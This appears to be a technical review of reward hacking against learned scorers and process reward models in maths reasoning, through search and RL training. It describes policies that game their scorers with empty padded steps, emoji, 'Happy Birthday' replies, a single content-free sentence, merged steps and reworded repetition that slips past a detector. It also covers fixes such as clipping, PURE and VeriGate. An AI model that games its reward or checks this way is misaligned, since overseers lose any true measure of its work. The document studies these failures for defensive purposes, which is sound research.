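$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\lambda s_j}} .$$

When λ is zero, every solution has the same chance of being picked. As λ grows, the choice approaches ordinary best-of-n. At λ = 10, a solution that scores 0.9 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.8. HedgeTune searches for the λ beyond which favouring high scores more strongly would no longer raise true quality. A third method, *best-of-Poisson*, draws the number of samples at random, which lets the developer adjust the average strength of selection smoothly.

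The first experiments used general text. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the scorer's ranking among the highest-scoring ones. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ improved expected quality by 10% over ordinary best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards. They then trained small, 44-million-parameter reward models on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong, and tuning λ again avoided the decline in quality. Where a reward model's scores conflicted with true quality throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

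Khalaf and colleagues report in their conference presentation that HedgeTune also reduced reward hacking on maths and other reasoning tasks. They highlight two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU Pro and GPQA, and say the method helped even with 8-billion-parameter reward models.

HedgeTune is vulnerable to distribution shift because it assumes r(u) is the same in use as in calibration. If a developer calibrates on familiar problems and the scorer overrates more wrong solutions on harder ones, the chosen n will be too high. Using a single n for all problems is also a compromise, since the best n can differ between problems.

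*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines language models and reward models to score solutions, and calibrates their weights on a small set of solutions with known grades. The calibrated combination kept improving with more samples and beat best-of-N with various single reward models. Its success depends on how much the models' errors overlap, because a second scorer adds little protection if it overrates the same solutions as the first.

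### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Most search experiments count a solution as correct if its final answer is right. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check the reasoning behind correct final answers for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts. The annotators could ignore small slips that did not affect the answer.

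In the main test, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B each attempted 90 problems from AIME, an American invitational competition, and a 72-billion-parameter ORM chose among their solutions. Apparent and human-checked accuracy both generally rose with the number of samples, but the gap between them persisted because the ORM still selected some faulty solutions.

Some of the faults were severe. On a 2022 AIME problem, Llama 3.1 70B wrote seven headings describing what it would calculate, did none of the calculations, and gave the correct answer, 245. It may have remembered the answer, since the problem had long been public. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model needed the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. It calculated the sum as 3.318 instead of 3.847, but the whole-number part is 3 either way.

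As in ProcessBench, correct answers to harder problems more often came with faulty reasoning. The rate also depended on the type of model. On AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in maths had a lower share of faulty solutions among its correct answers than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B, which skipped more steps and made more logical errors.

These faults inflate coverage in particular, because only one of the many samples has to reach the right answer, even by faulty reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-72B on AIME, coverage was far above best-of-N accuracy when the answer checker did the grading, but the gap was smaller when people graded the reasoning. Some of the solutions with correct answers that a scorer seems to miss are therefore ones a careful reader would also reject.

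Language models could not reliably replace the human annotators. On a set of 453 solutions, GPT-4o and both large policies did poorly at identifying faulty solutions with correct answers. The study did not include models that reason at length before answering, and its human-checked tests had only 90 or 100 problems each, so its results are weak evidence of how often the strongest models of late 2026 make such errors.

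### When step-level search falls behind

Best-of-N uses the scorer once, after the policy has finished every solution. Step-level search uses it at every step, so a scoring mistake can discard a good solution before the policy completes it. Yu and colleagues tested how this affects coverage.

They used the beam search described earlier, which considers K candidates per step and keeps b paths, and compared its b complete solutions with b solutions sampled independently from the policy. They raised b from 1 to 32 while keeping K at eight times b. In a separate test, they fixed b at 8 and raised only K.

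Yu and colleagues tested search in four settings. In two, they trained and tested the policy and the scorer on the same dataset, either GSM8K or MATH. In the other two, they left level 4 or level 5 of MATH out of training and tested only on problems from that level. The policies were fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, but they used only DeepSeekMath in the settings with a missing level. They guided the search with either an OVM trained on the policy's own solutions or a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels.

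On GSM8K, PRM-guided search that kept one path covered over 20 percentage points more problems than a single sample. This advantage disappeared by 16 paths, and at 32 paths the search was about 5 points behind independent sampling. On MATH, OVM-guided search fell behind independent sampling at only four paths.

The table shows the difference in coverage between search and independent sampling for DeepSeekMath on MATH, in percentage points. Positive numbers favour search.

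| Test problems | OVM, 1 path | OVM, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, missing from training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, missing from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

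Search did better than independent sampling in every row with one path and worse in every row with 32. Its coverage still rose as paths were added, but more slowly than that of independent sampling. Raising only K did not improve coverage and sometimes reduced it.

Distribution shift clearly hurt OVM-guided search. When training left out level 5, its deficit at 32 paths grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points, and its advantage with one path almost disappeared. The deficit of PRM-guided search grew only from 37.8 to 39.1 points, or about two problems on this test set, possibly because the PRM was already grading unfamiliar solutions. Other models had written the solutions in its training data.

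The policy had not trained on problems from the missing level either, so the comparison changed both the scorer and the solutions it graded. Isolating the scorer's effect would require training the policy on every level and leaving one out only for the scorer.

### What the comparison leaves open

Because K was eight times b, search generated about eight times as much text as independent sampling with the same number of final solutions. This makes search's deficit at 32 paths more striking and its advantage with one path less so. A fairer comparison for one-path search would be best-of-8, which generates about as much text and also uses the scorer to choose.

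Coverage also differs from the accuracy of the returned answer. Suppose independent sampling covers 80% of problems but the scorer selects a correct solution for only 45%, while search covers 60% and the scorer selects a correct one for 50%. Search would have lower coverage, the measure Yu and colleagues use, but would return more correct answers. They point out that coverage is the right measure when something can reliably identify a correct solution, as in automated theorem proving. For ordinary maths problems, it is only an upper limit on accuracy. Coverage also counts correct answers with faulty reasoning, which may favour the method that makes more independent attempts.

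The PRM results call for particular caution because Yu and colleagues found that the Math-Shepherd data was noisy and lacked labels for some steps. They suspected that this made their PRM weaker than their OVM. They did not test larger scorers or more training data.

Finally, beam search loses variety even when the scorer does no harm. If a system generates eight continuations for each of 32 paths and keeps 32 of the 256 candidates at random, about a third of the paths will have no continuation among those kept. After eight such steps, the 32 finished solutions would descend from only about eight different first steps, whereas 32 independent samples would each have a separate beginning. If continuations of the same path get similar scores, selecting by score removes variety even faster. Yu and colleagues favored non-duplicate steps, but two differently worded steps can still begin the same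 wrong approach.

### How the study assigns the blame

Yu and colleagues attribute the deficit mainly to the scorer. To support this, they analysed failed OVM-guided searches with 64 candidates per step and 8 kept paths. They called a candidate valid if the policy could complete it to the right answer in at least one of 4 attempts on GSM8K or 16 on MATH.

A failure counted as a generation error if the policy produced no valid candidate at some step, and as a selection error if it produced at least one but the OVM kept none of them. By this rule, selection errors caused 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the test. The share was not higher on the harder problems. For DeepSeekMath, it was 89% on GSM8K and 80% on MATH.

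The rule tends to attribute too many failures to the scorer. Suppose a problem is so hard that every completion of every candidate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching the right answer. With 64 candidates and 16 completions each, there is a 64% chance that at least one candidate counts as valid. That candidate is no better than the others, so no scorer could be expected to recognise it. When at least one candidate counts as valid, keeping eight at random would lose all the valid ones about 81% of the time, and the rule would attribute each of those losses to selection. The rule also counts a faulty step as valid if one of its completions happens to reach the right answer.

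Two other findings better support the claim that the OVM was a bottleneck. Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidates at the first step to as many as 256. More problems then had a valid candidate, but the OVM and the PRM kept a valid one for only slightly more problems, and sometimes for fewer. Keeping more paths narrowed this gap, but even 16 paths did not close it. Failures were also most common at steps where few candidates were valid. Search is supposed to be most useful there, because independent sampling rarely finds a correct solution.

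### Relying less on the scorer

Yu and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the damage. The first method chooses candidates at random, with higher chances for higher scores, using the same kind of formula as soft best-of-n. A temperature setting controls how strongly the choice depends on the scores. The second method completes each candidate once and combines the completed solution's score with the candidate's own. The table shows how much each method changed the rate at which a selection step kept a valid path, in percentage points.

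| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Level 4 missing | Level 5 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, temperature 0.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +8.7 | +5.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 1 | +2.0 | +5.4 | +11.8 | +10.3 |
| Random choice, temperature 10 | +1.6 | +6.1 | +11.2 | +11.2 |
| One completion, half the weight | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| One completion, all the weight | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

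Sampling candidates at temperature 10 kept a valid path more often than the OVM's ranking did, even though the choice was almost purely random. OVM scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, so a candidate with a score of 1 was only about 11% more likely to be chosen than one with a score of 0. The benefit was largest on the unfamiliar problems.

This could mean that the OVM ranked valid paths below invalid ones, or that the eight highest-ranked candidates were too similar, so they tended to be all valid or all invalid. A random set is more varied, so it is more likely to include at least one valid path. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the second fits the loss of variety in beam search.

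Completing each candidate helped less and took far more computation, since 64 candidates per step meant writing 64 complete solutions at every step. The same OVM also graded the completed solutions, so the improvement when all the weight went to the completed solution suggests that the OVM judged finished solutions better than partial ones. This result doesn't show what would happen if an independent check graded the completed solutions.

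Yu and colleagues measured all these gains on single selection steps that they had recorded from ordinary searches. They did not report coverage for complete searches using either method. A search that chose nearly at random at every step would lose most of the benefit of a scorer. It would resemble independent sampling but use more compute.

### An impossible constraint that scored 0.973

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a selection error. During a beam search, one step introduced the constraint 5 ≤ x ≤ −5, which no number can satisfy. The intended constraint may have been −5 ≤ x ≤ 5. The PRM gave the step a score of 0.973, and the search ended with a wrong answer.

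They attribute this to PRMs learning to reward features that accompany correct steps in the training data, such as certain phrases or step lengths, but do not make a step correct. They try to remove the influence of these features without retraining the PRM. For each layer of the PRM, they train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that represents the layer's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They label steps that are wrong but score highly, then look for features whose activity differs between these steps and all others.

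To grade a new step, the method sets a suspicious feature Z to each of its typical values in turn, gets a score R from the PRM each time, and averages the scores according to how common each value is:

$$R_{\text{adjusted}}=\sum_{z}R(Z=z)\,P(Z=z).$$

Suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps, and a wrong step scores 0.95 with the feature active but 0.45 with it switched off. The wrong step's adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.55. If a correct step's score barely depends on the feature, the adjustment would barely change it.

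Song and colleagues tested the method with two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Math-Shepherd's and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, and three policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With a beam width of 4, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. Accuracy improved for every combination of PRM and policy. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on the scores.

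The adjustment lowered the scores of overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average, which would leave the impossible constraint with a score of around 0.93. Small changes can still alter the outcome when candidates have similar scores, but most of the overrating remained. The method also assumes that the chosen features are unrelated to correctness. A feature could differ between the two groups because overrated steps come from harder problems, for example, and the statistical test would not reveal this.

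In an earlier version of their paper, Song and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in 49.5% of cases that ended in an error. This figure is doubtful because two further solutions that they label as reward hacking are correct. They say the first is missing a minus sign, but the printed solution includes it, and the final answer of −256 is right. They criticise the second for a claim about perpendicular lines that it does not make, and its answer of 2√5 is also right. If the labels behind the 49.5% contain similar mistakes, the true share could be quite different.

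The earlier version also includes results for a beam width of 2. Doubling the width to 4 left average accuracy almost unchanged on both datasets, with or without the adjustment. At least in this small range, improving the scorer raised accuracy more than widening the search did.

### Searching a tree instead of a single beam

Other search methods try to limit the harm from a single overrated path. Wang and colleagues tested two of them with a 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM. One of them, *diverse verifier tree search*, divides the search into separate subtrees. In each subtree, it samples four possible next steps, looks a few steps ahead, and keeps the step with the best score. An overrated path can crowd out alternatives only within its own subtree, so the search preserves more variety than an ordinary beam.

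*Monte Carlo tree search* can also return to a path that it had set aside. Starting from the problem, it repeatedly moves to the next step with the highest value of

$$v+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{parent}}}}{N+1},$$

where v is the estimated value of the step, based on PRM scores, P is the weight that the policy gives it, N is the number of earlier visits to it, N_parent is the number of visits to the step before it, and c controls how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search revisits the same step, so alternatives eventually get a turn. If the PRM overrates a wrong step by a wide enough margin, though, the search will keep coming back to it.

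On 100 MATH problems, with Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model as policies, accuracy generally rose with the number of solutions under both methods. Human-checked accuracy rose too, so the gain did not come only from correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. This result is more favourable than that of Yu and colleagues, but it measures the accuracy of the selected answer and comes from a newer PRM and a smaller test. The gap between apparent and human-checked accuracy also persisted here, so grading every step had not kept faulty reasoning out of the selected solutions.

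### Where search still helps

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-N, giving both the same sample budget. They used one of Google's PaLM 2 models and divided MATH problems into five groups by how often the model solved them. Beam search did better overall with small budgets but lost its advantage with large ones.

The result depended on the difficulty of the problems. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew, which suggests that it was exploiting errors in the PRM. On the third and fourth groups, it consistently beat best-of-N. On the hardest group, neither method made much progress. Some solutions from heavily optimised searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others were only one or two steps long.

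Different measures may explain why this seems to conflict with the results by difficulty from Yu and colleagues, whose searches lost least on the easiest problems. With 32 attempts at an easy problem, almost any method finds at least one correct solution, so search has little coverage to lose. But the scorer still has to choose which solution to return, which is harder when the search has collected solutions that the scorer overrates. On problems of medium difficulty, correct steps are rare enough for guidance to help but common enough for the policy to find them. This fits the one-path results from Yu and colleagues, in which search gained most on levels 2 to 4.

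A PRM also has to suit the policy whose solutions it scores. Snell and colleagues first trained a PRM on PRM800K, which contains solutions written by GPT-4. When PaLM 2 wrote the solutions, even best-of-N easily exploited the PRM's errors. They suspected the cause was a difference between the two models' steps, so they switched to labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts. Beam search applies the PRM far more often than best-of-N does, so a mismatch is likely to do more harm in beam search.

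The benefit of search also depends on the budget and on whether the final answer can be checked. Search helps most when a developer can generate only a few candidates per step and has to return one answer without checking it. If a program can verify the result, as with a formal proof, independent sampling becomes more attractive as the budget grows, because every additional correct solution counts and the scorer cannot discard it early.

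Snell and colleagues chose a method and its settings for each level of problem difficulty. This approach came close to or exceeded the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 16 samples instead of 64. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem and did not include that computation in the comparison. In practice, a developer would need an estimate that takes much less computation and still works on unfamiliar problems.

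## Training experiments that reward a learned scorer's grade

Search methods can only choose among solutions that the policy already writes. Best-of-N makes any particular solution at most N times as likely as in a single attempt. Even with N = 1,000, it will almost never return an overrated solution that the policy writes once in ten billion attempts. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from a policy that earlier updates have changed.

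Suppose a scorer gives a little extra reward for every superfluous step. After finishing a solution, the policy has a 10% chance of adding such a step, and the same chance of adding another after each one. At first, only one solution in ten billion has ten or more superfluous steps. But 57% of groups of eight solutions contain at least one with a superfluous step, and training makes such solutions more common. Once the chance of adding another step reaches 50%, about one solution in a thousand has ten or more, and at 90%, about a third do.

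The scorer's error rate on the starting policy's solutions is therefore a poor guide to how well the scorer will work in training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the scorer makes it.

### Gaining reward by adding steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested whether learned grades help when the correct answers are already known. (This is a different team from the Gao and colleagues who fitted the overoptimisation curves.) They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO and rewarded each solution with

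$$5c+\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k ,$$

where c is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and r_k is a PRM's score for step k of K. A small penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from its original version. In another run, they replaced the sum with an ORM's single grade for the whole solution. The PRM learned from Math-Shepherd-style labels.

Rewarding only correct answers raised the policy's accuracy on MATH from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding the outcome reward model's grade to the reward made no difference, and Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the grade only estimates correctness, which the reward already includes. Adding the process reward model's scores cut accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, less than half its level before training.

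The policy had learned to write many short steps with almost no content. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9. Later steps were single words or an emoji. The PRM gave these low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20, but each one still increased the reward because the step scores were added together. The whole response received a reward of 146.42, while a correct answer was worth 5.

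Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step rewards. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets any positive result to zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one costs something, so extra steps can't raise the total. *Differencing*, which they call Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The last step gets no PRM reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. When these rewards are added up, every score except the first cancels:

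$$(r_1-r_2)+(r_2-r_3)+\dots+(r_{K-2}-r_{K-1})+r_{K-1}=r_1 .$$

The Jeff and Brad problem shows the effect. As before, the PRM scores the steps of the sound solution 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, and those of the wrong one 0.95, 0.95, 0.1 and 0.6. The padded versions add ten harmless steps at the end, each scoring 0.9. The table gives the total reward with a clipping threshold of 0.9, including 5 for a correct answer.

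| Solution | Summed scores | Clipped scores | Differenced scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8.7 | 5.0 | 5.95 |
| Sound, padded | 17.7 | 5.0 | 5.95 |
| Wrong | 2.6 | −1.1 | 0.95 |
| Wrong, padded | 11.6 | −1.1 | 0.95 |

With summed scores, the padded wrong solution beats the unpadded sound one, even though the sound one earns 5 points for correctness. Seven harmless steps would be enough padding to do this. With either change, padding adds nothing to the score and the sound solution stays well ahead.

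Although differencing leaves only the first score in the total, the PRM can still guide training on later steps. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on, which for step k is r_k plus the reward for correctness. In the wrong solution, the correct step "5x = 100" gets 0.95 and the false step "x = 25" gets 0.1.

Clipping and differencing each stopped the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differencing and 31.4% with both. Normalising the PRM's scores only delayed the collapse, and accuracy fell from 29.7% after two passes to 12.4% after five. In tests on artificially padded solutions, dividing the rewards by the number of steps or subtracting a fixed penalty for each step could still favour some kinds of repetition over the original solution.

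The PRM itself contributed little. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using both changes moved MATH accuracy by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding correctness alone, measured on the policy's most probable output. With random sampling, the gains were 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Valuing a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, blame most PRM reward hacking on the practice of summing step rewards. Their method, PURE, changes how much credit each step receives. If w is the step with the lowest score in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

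$$G_t=\begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w,\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w.\end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. For the wrong solution to the Jeff and Brad problem, the two rules give these credits:

| Step | PRM score | Summed credit | Summed credit after padding | PURE credit, padded or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 2.60 | 11.60 | 0.10 |
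| 2 | 0.95 | 1.65 | 10.65 | 0.10 |
| 3 ("x = 25") | 0.10 | 0.70 | 9.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 9.60 | 0 |

After padding, the summed rule gives the false step 9.7, more than the sound solution's first step would get from its PRM scores. Under PURE, the policy can gain only by improving or omitting its worst step.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by giving low scores much larger weights:

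$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j}e^{-r_j/T}}\;r_i .$$

The rest of the training program can then keep summing rewards as usual. With Cheng and colleagues' setting of T = 0.1, the wrong solution's total is 0.104, and adding ten harmless steps raises it only to 0.106.

The PRM trained for PURE on the human labels of PRM800K could give wrong steps negative scores, but summing the step scores still failed. In one nine-step response, the first three steps described a plan and the rest carried out a flawed calculation. Summing made the planning steps more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the policy could raise its reward by planning and never calculating. The PURE rule made all nine steps less likely, and it lowered the probability of the first wrong step the most.

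Both runs with summed rewards collapsed by the 25th training step, including the one that also rewarded some correct answers. By step 80, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math policy averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training. The PURE runs stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

Cheng and colleagues compared three rewards on three base models, using about 8,000 MATH problems. The mixed reward used the PRM on every problem and added a correctness reward on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks.

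| Base model | Before training | Correct answers only | PRM only | PRM and a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

On the Qwen2.5-Math models, the runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many training steps as the run with correctness rewards to reach the same accuracy on a MATH test set. The mixed reward did best on all three models, but there is reason to doubt its lead on two of them. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it beat correctness rewards by an average of five points, but almost all of that advantage comes from one set of 40 competition problems, where the mixed policy solved nine more. Its average lead on the other four benchmarks was 0.6 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, a separate comparison of values of T lists the same five scores for the mixed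 reward that the main results list for the PRM alone, so one of the two entries may be mislabeled.

The table uses the best saved version from each run, so it also leaves out what happened later. Every run that relied on the PRM alone eventually ended in reward hacking. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, this began around step 270, when correctness dropped sharply while the PRM's grades kept rising. The policy had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing.

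Cheng and colleagues explain that their PRM processes text from left to right, so its grade for such a reply can't reflect that no solution follows. The reply also contains no wrong step to penalise. The mixed reward avoided this hack because an empty reply never earns the correctness reward.

Another hack came from the baseline, the average that training subtracts to decide whether a step did better than expected. An early version subtracted the group's average step score once per step, so if two solutions had the same total score, the one with more steps lost more. The policy learned to omit the blank lines that separated its steps, which turned the whole solution into one long step and prevented the PRM from checking it step by step. Cheng and colleagues switched to a baseline that did not depend on the number of steps.

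Training could collapse even when the reward was based partly on correct answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the PRM rewards in one run, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted, and performance collapsed within five updates. They tried treating repetitive responses as wrong, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which their detector missed. The PRM did not penalise the repetition either, which they attribute to the absence of such text from its training data.

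The PRM had done well in two ordinary tests, neither of which included empty replies. Using it to choose among 1,024 solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave 62.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. The PRM's average score on ProcessBench was slightly higher than that of the best open PRM in the original benchmark paper.

### Using the PRM only when every attempt fails

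As noted earlier, an answer checker gives no training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same reward. If the policy's chance of solving a problem is p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability

$$p^G+(1-p)^G .$$

A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing all eight attempts at it. *VeriGate* reports that the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got no reward on 45.6% of MATH training problems, and still got none on 39.9% after one pass of GRPO.

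The method uses an answer checker when a group contains both right and wrong answers. It uses a PRM, usually Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, only when every answer is wrong. The team compared this with using the PRM for every group, where the reward was the product of a solution's step scores. The table shows accuracy for separately trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
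|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 71.11% | 39.80% | 15.10% |
| Product of PRM scores | 31.16% | 14.20% | 3.61% |
| Answer checker, with the product when all attempts fail | 71.00% | 39.60% | 25.30% |
| Summed PRM scores | 67.70% | 34.00% | 7.23% |
| Answer checker, with summed PRM scores when all attempts fail | 72.10% | 41.60% | 27.71% |

The first two GSM8K figures, 71.11% and 31.16%, belong to two policies trained with different rewards, though Gupta and Joshi's survey prints an arrow between them as if one policy's accuracy had fallen. Applying the same product only to failed groups gave 71.00%, so that restriction alone prevented the loss of accuracy.

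The full method, in the last row, also replaces the product with a sum for each step, which adds the step's own score to all later ones. It then subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation. The paper proves that raising or rescaling all the sums by the same amount leaves the training signal unchanged, so a policy gains nothing from a trick that affects every solution in a group equally. GRPO's usual comparison within a group has the same property for whole-solution rewards, so this property can't explain why one reward failed and the other did not.

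The proof does not cover a trick that only some solutions use. In a group made up of the wrong Jeff and Brad solution and its padded copy, the average total over all 18 steps is about 5.4. The false step "x = 25" has a total of 0.7 in the short version and 9.7 in the padded one, so training would discourage it in the first and reinforce it in the second. Limiting the PRM to failed groups reduces how often this can happen, but it concentrates the PRM's influence on the hardest problems, where, according to the paper's own measurements, its scores match correctness less well.

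Training the 7-billion-parameter policy with the product of PRM scores as the reward did almost no harm. Its GSM8K accuracy was 92.00%, compared with 92.33% when trained with the answer checker. The policy's larger size may not be the reason, because the team also trained it differently. They updated all the weights of the smaller policy but trained only a small set of added weights in the larger one, which may have limited how far the larger policy could change.

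*VeriGate* reports relative accuracy gains, averaged over six benchmarks, of about 20% for the small policy and 12% for the large one, which has 7 billion parameters. More than two thirds of the 12% comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two. In absolute terms, the large policy's average accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

The harm from the PRM also depended on the training problems. When the team trained the small policy only on the 2,969 MATH problems where all its attempts had failed, it scored 64.5% on GSM8K with the product reward, compared with 49.4% with the answer checker and 68.0% with the full method. An answer checker rewards few attempts on such problems, so even a flawed scorer may provide a more useful signal.

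Reward hacking still appeared in that setting. On the hard problems, the policy trained on the product got an average grade of 0.51 from the Qwen PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's PRM, which was not used in training. The *VeriGate* policy got 0.20 from the Qwen PRM and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd's. The team takes this as a sign of better reasoning, but both policies answered under 2% of the problems correctly. The gap between the two PRMs' grades is good evidence that the first policy had learned what the Qwen PRM in particular grades highly, but much weaker evidence that the *VeriGate* policy reasoned well.

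Wrong solutions with high PRM grades were longer than other wrong solutions, in both words and steps. A solution's reward is the product of its step scores, so adding steps does not raise it. Ten extra steps scored at 0.9 each would multiply the reward by 0.35, and ten at 0.99 would multiply it by 0.90. The PRM must therefore have given the steps of these long solutions very high scores, perhaps because it favoured their orderly layout.

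### Updating the scorer as the policy changes

Another response to distribution shift is to keep training the scorer on the policy's latest solutions. This takes a lot of work with an ordinary PRM, which needs new step labels each time. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PRIME, whose scorer needs no step labels because it learns from final answers alone.

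The scorer consists of two copies of a language model, one of which stays fixed while the other learns. For each token yₜ, the reward is

$$r(y_t)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{fixed}}(y_t)},$$

where each π is the probability that the copy assigns to the token given the text before it. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token that the trained copy finds twice as likely as the fixed one earns about 0.035. Adding up the rewards gives a score for the whole solution. Training adjusts the first copy so that this total predicts whether the final answer is right, and the token rewards follow from it without any step labels.

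After each round of attempts, an answer checker marks the solutions and the scorer learns from those marks. The policy then trains on both the token rewards and answer correctness. The two copies start out identical to the policy, so every token reward is zero at first.

Cui and colleagues compared this scorer with EurusPRM, which they had trained beforehand on 500,000 additional solutions from Llama and Qwen models. They kept EurusPRM fixed in one run and updated it in another. During training, they measured how often each scorer rated a correct solution above a wrong one. The fixed scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while both updated scorers improved.

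They attribute the decline to overoptimisation and distribution shift. Part of it could simply be that stronger policies make mistakes that are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found, which might lower a fixed scorer's accuracy even if the policy never exploited it. The updated scorers also faced improving policies, but their accuracy still rose, so retraining offset the decline whatever its cause.

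Training with the scorer that started untrained produced a better policy than training with either version of EurusPRM. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because that scorer learned only from the policy's own output.

PRIME also gives better evidence than the earlier studies that adding step-level rewards to answer checking can help. Starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model, the team trained one policy with PRIME and another on correctness alone. After 240 training steps, average accuracy on seven maths and coding benchmarks was 41.0% with PRIME and 36.9% without. Each training step took 680 seconds with PRIME instead of 531, but PRIME needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward. Its advantage persisted in an 800-step run.

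PRIME's scorer learns from checked answers, so it can't replace an answer checker on problems whose answers nobody knows. The experiment also rewarded correctness throughout, so it shows that a fixed scorer became less accurate, but not how the policy would have behaved if that scorer's grade had been its only reward.

### PRM rewards on AIME problems

*Reward Under Attack* describes training runs that used GRPO to train the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on AIME 2024 problems, with a PRM's grade as the only reward.

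With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%, about one problem in 30. The policy wrote elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

To find out how much of the reward depended on wording, the team took the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average grades were:

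- 0.246 for the policy before training
- 0.641 for the trained policy
- 0.472 for the trained policy's solutions after rephrasing.

Training had raised the grade by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. The team calls the other 57% the content component, but it need not reflect better mathematics, because rephrasing can leave a solution's length, number of steps and general layout unchanged, and a PRM may reward those too.

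The 43% could also be too high, because the experiment did not test how rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions changes the same PRM's grades. Rephrasing barely changed the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM's grades in the static tests, but the smaller PRM in this experiment may be more sensitive to wording in general.

Training against the Qwen PRM failed faster. The reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy learned to answer every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The team graded each response by its lowest step score, and this sentence contained no mathematical claim that could be wrong.

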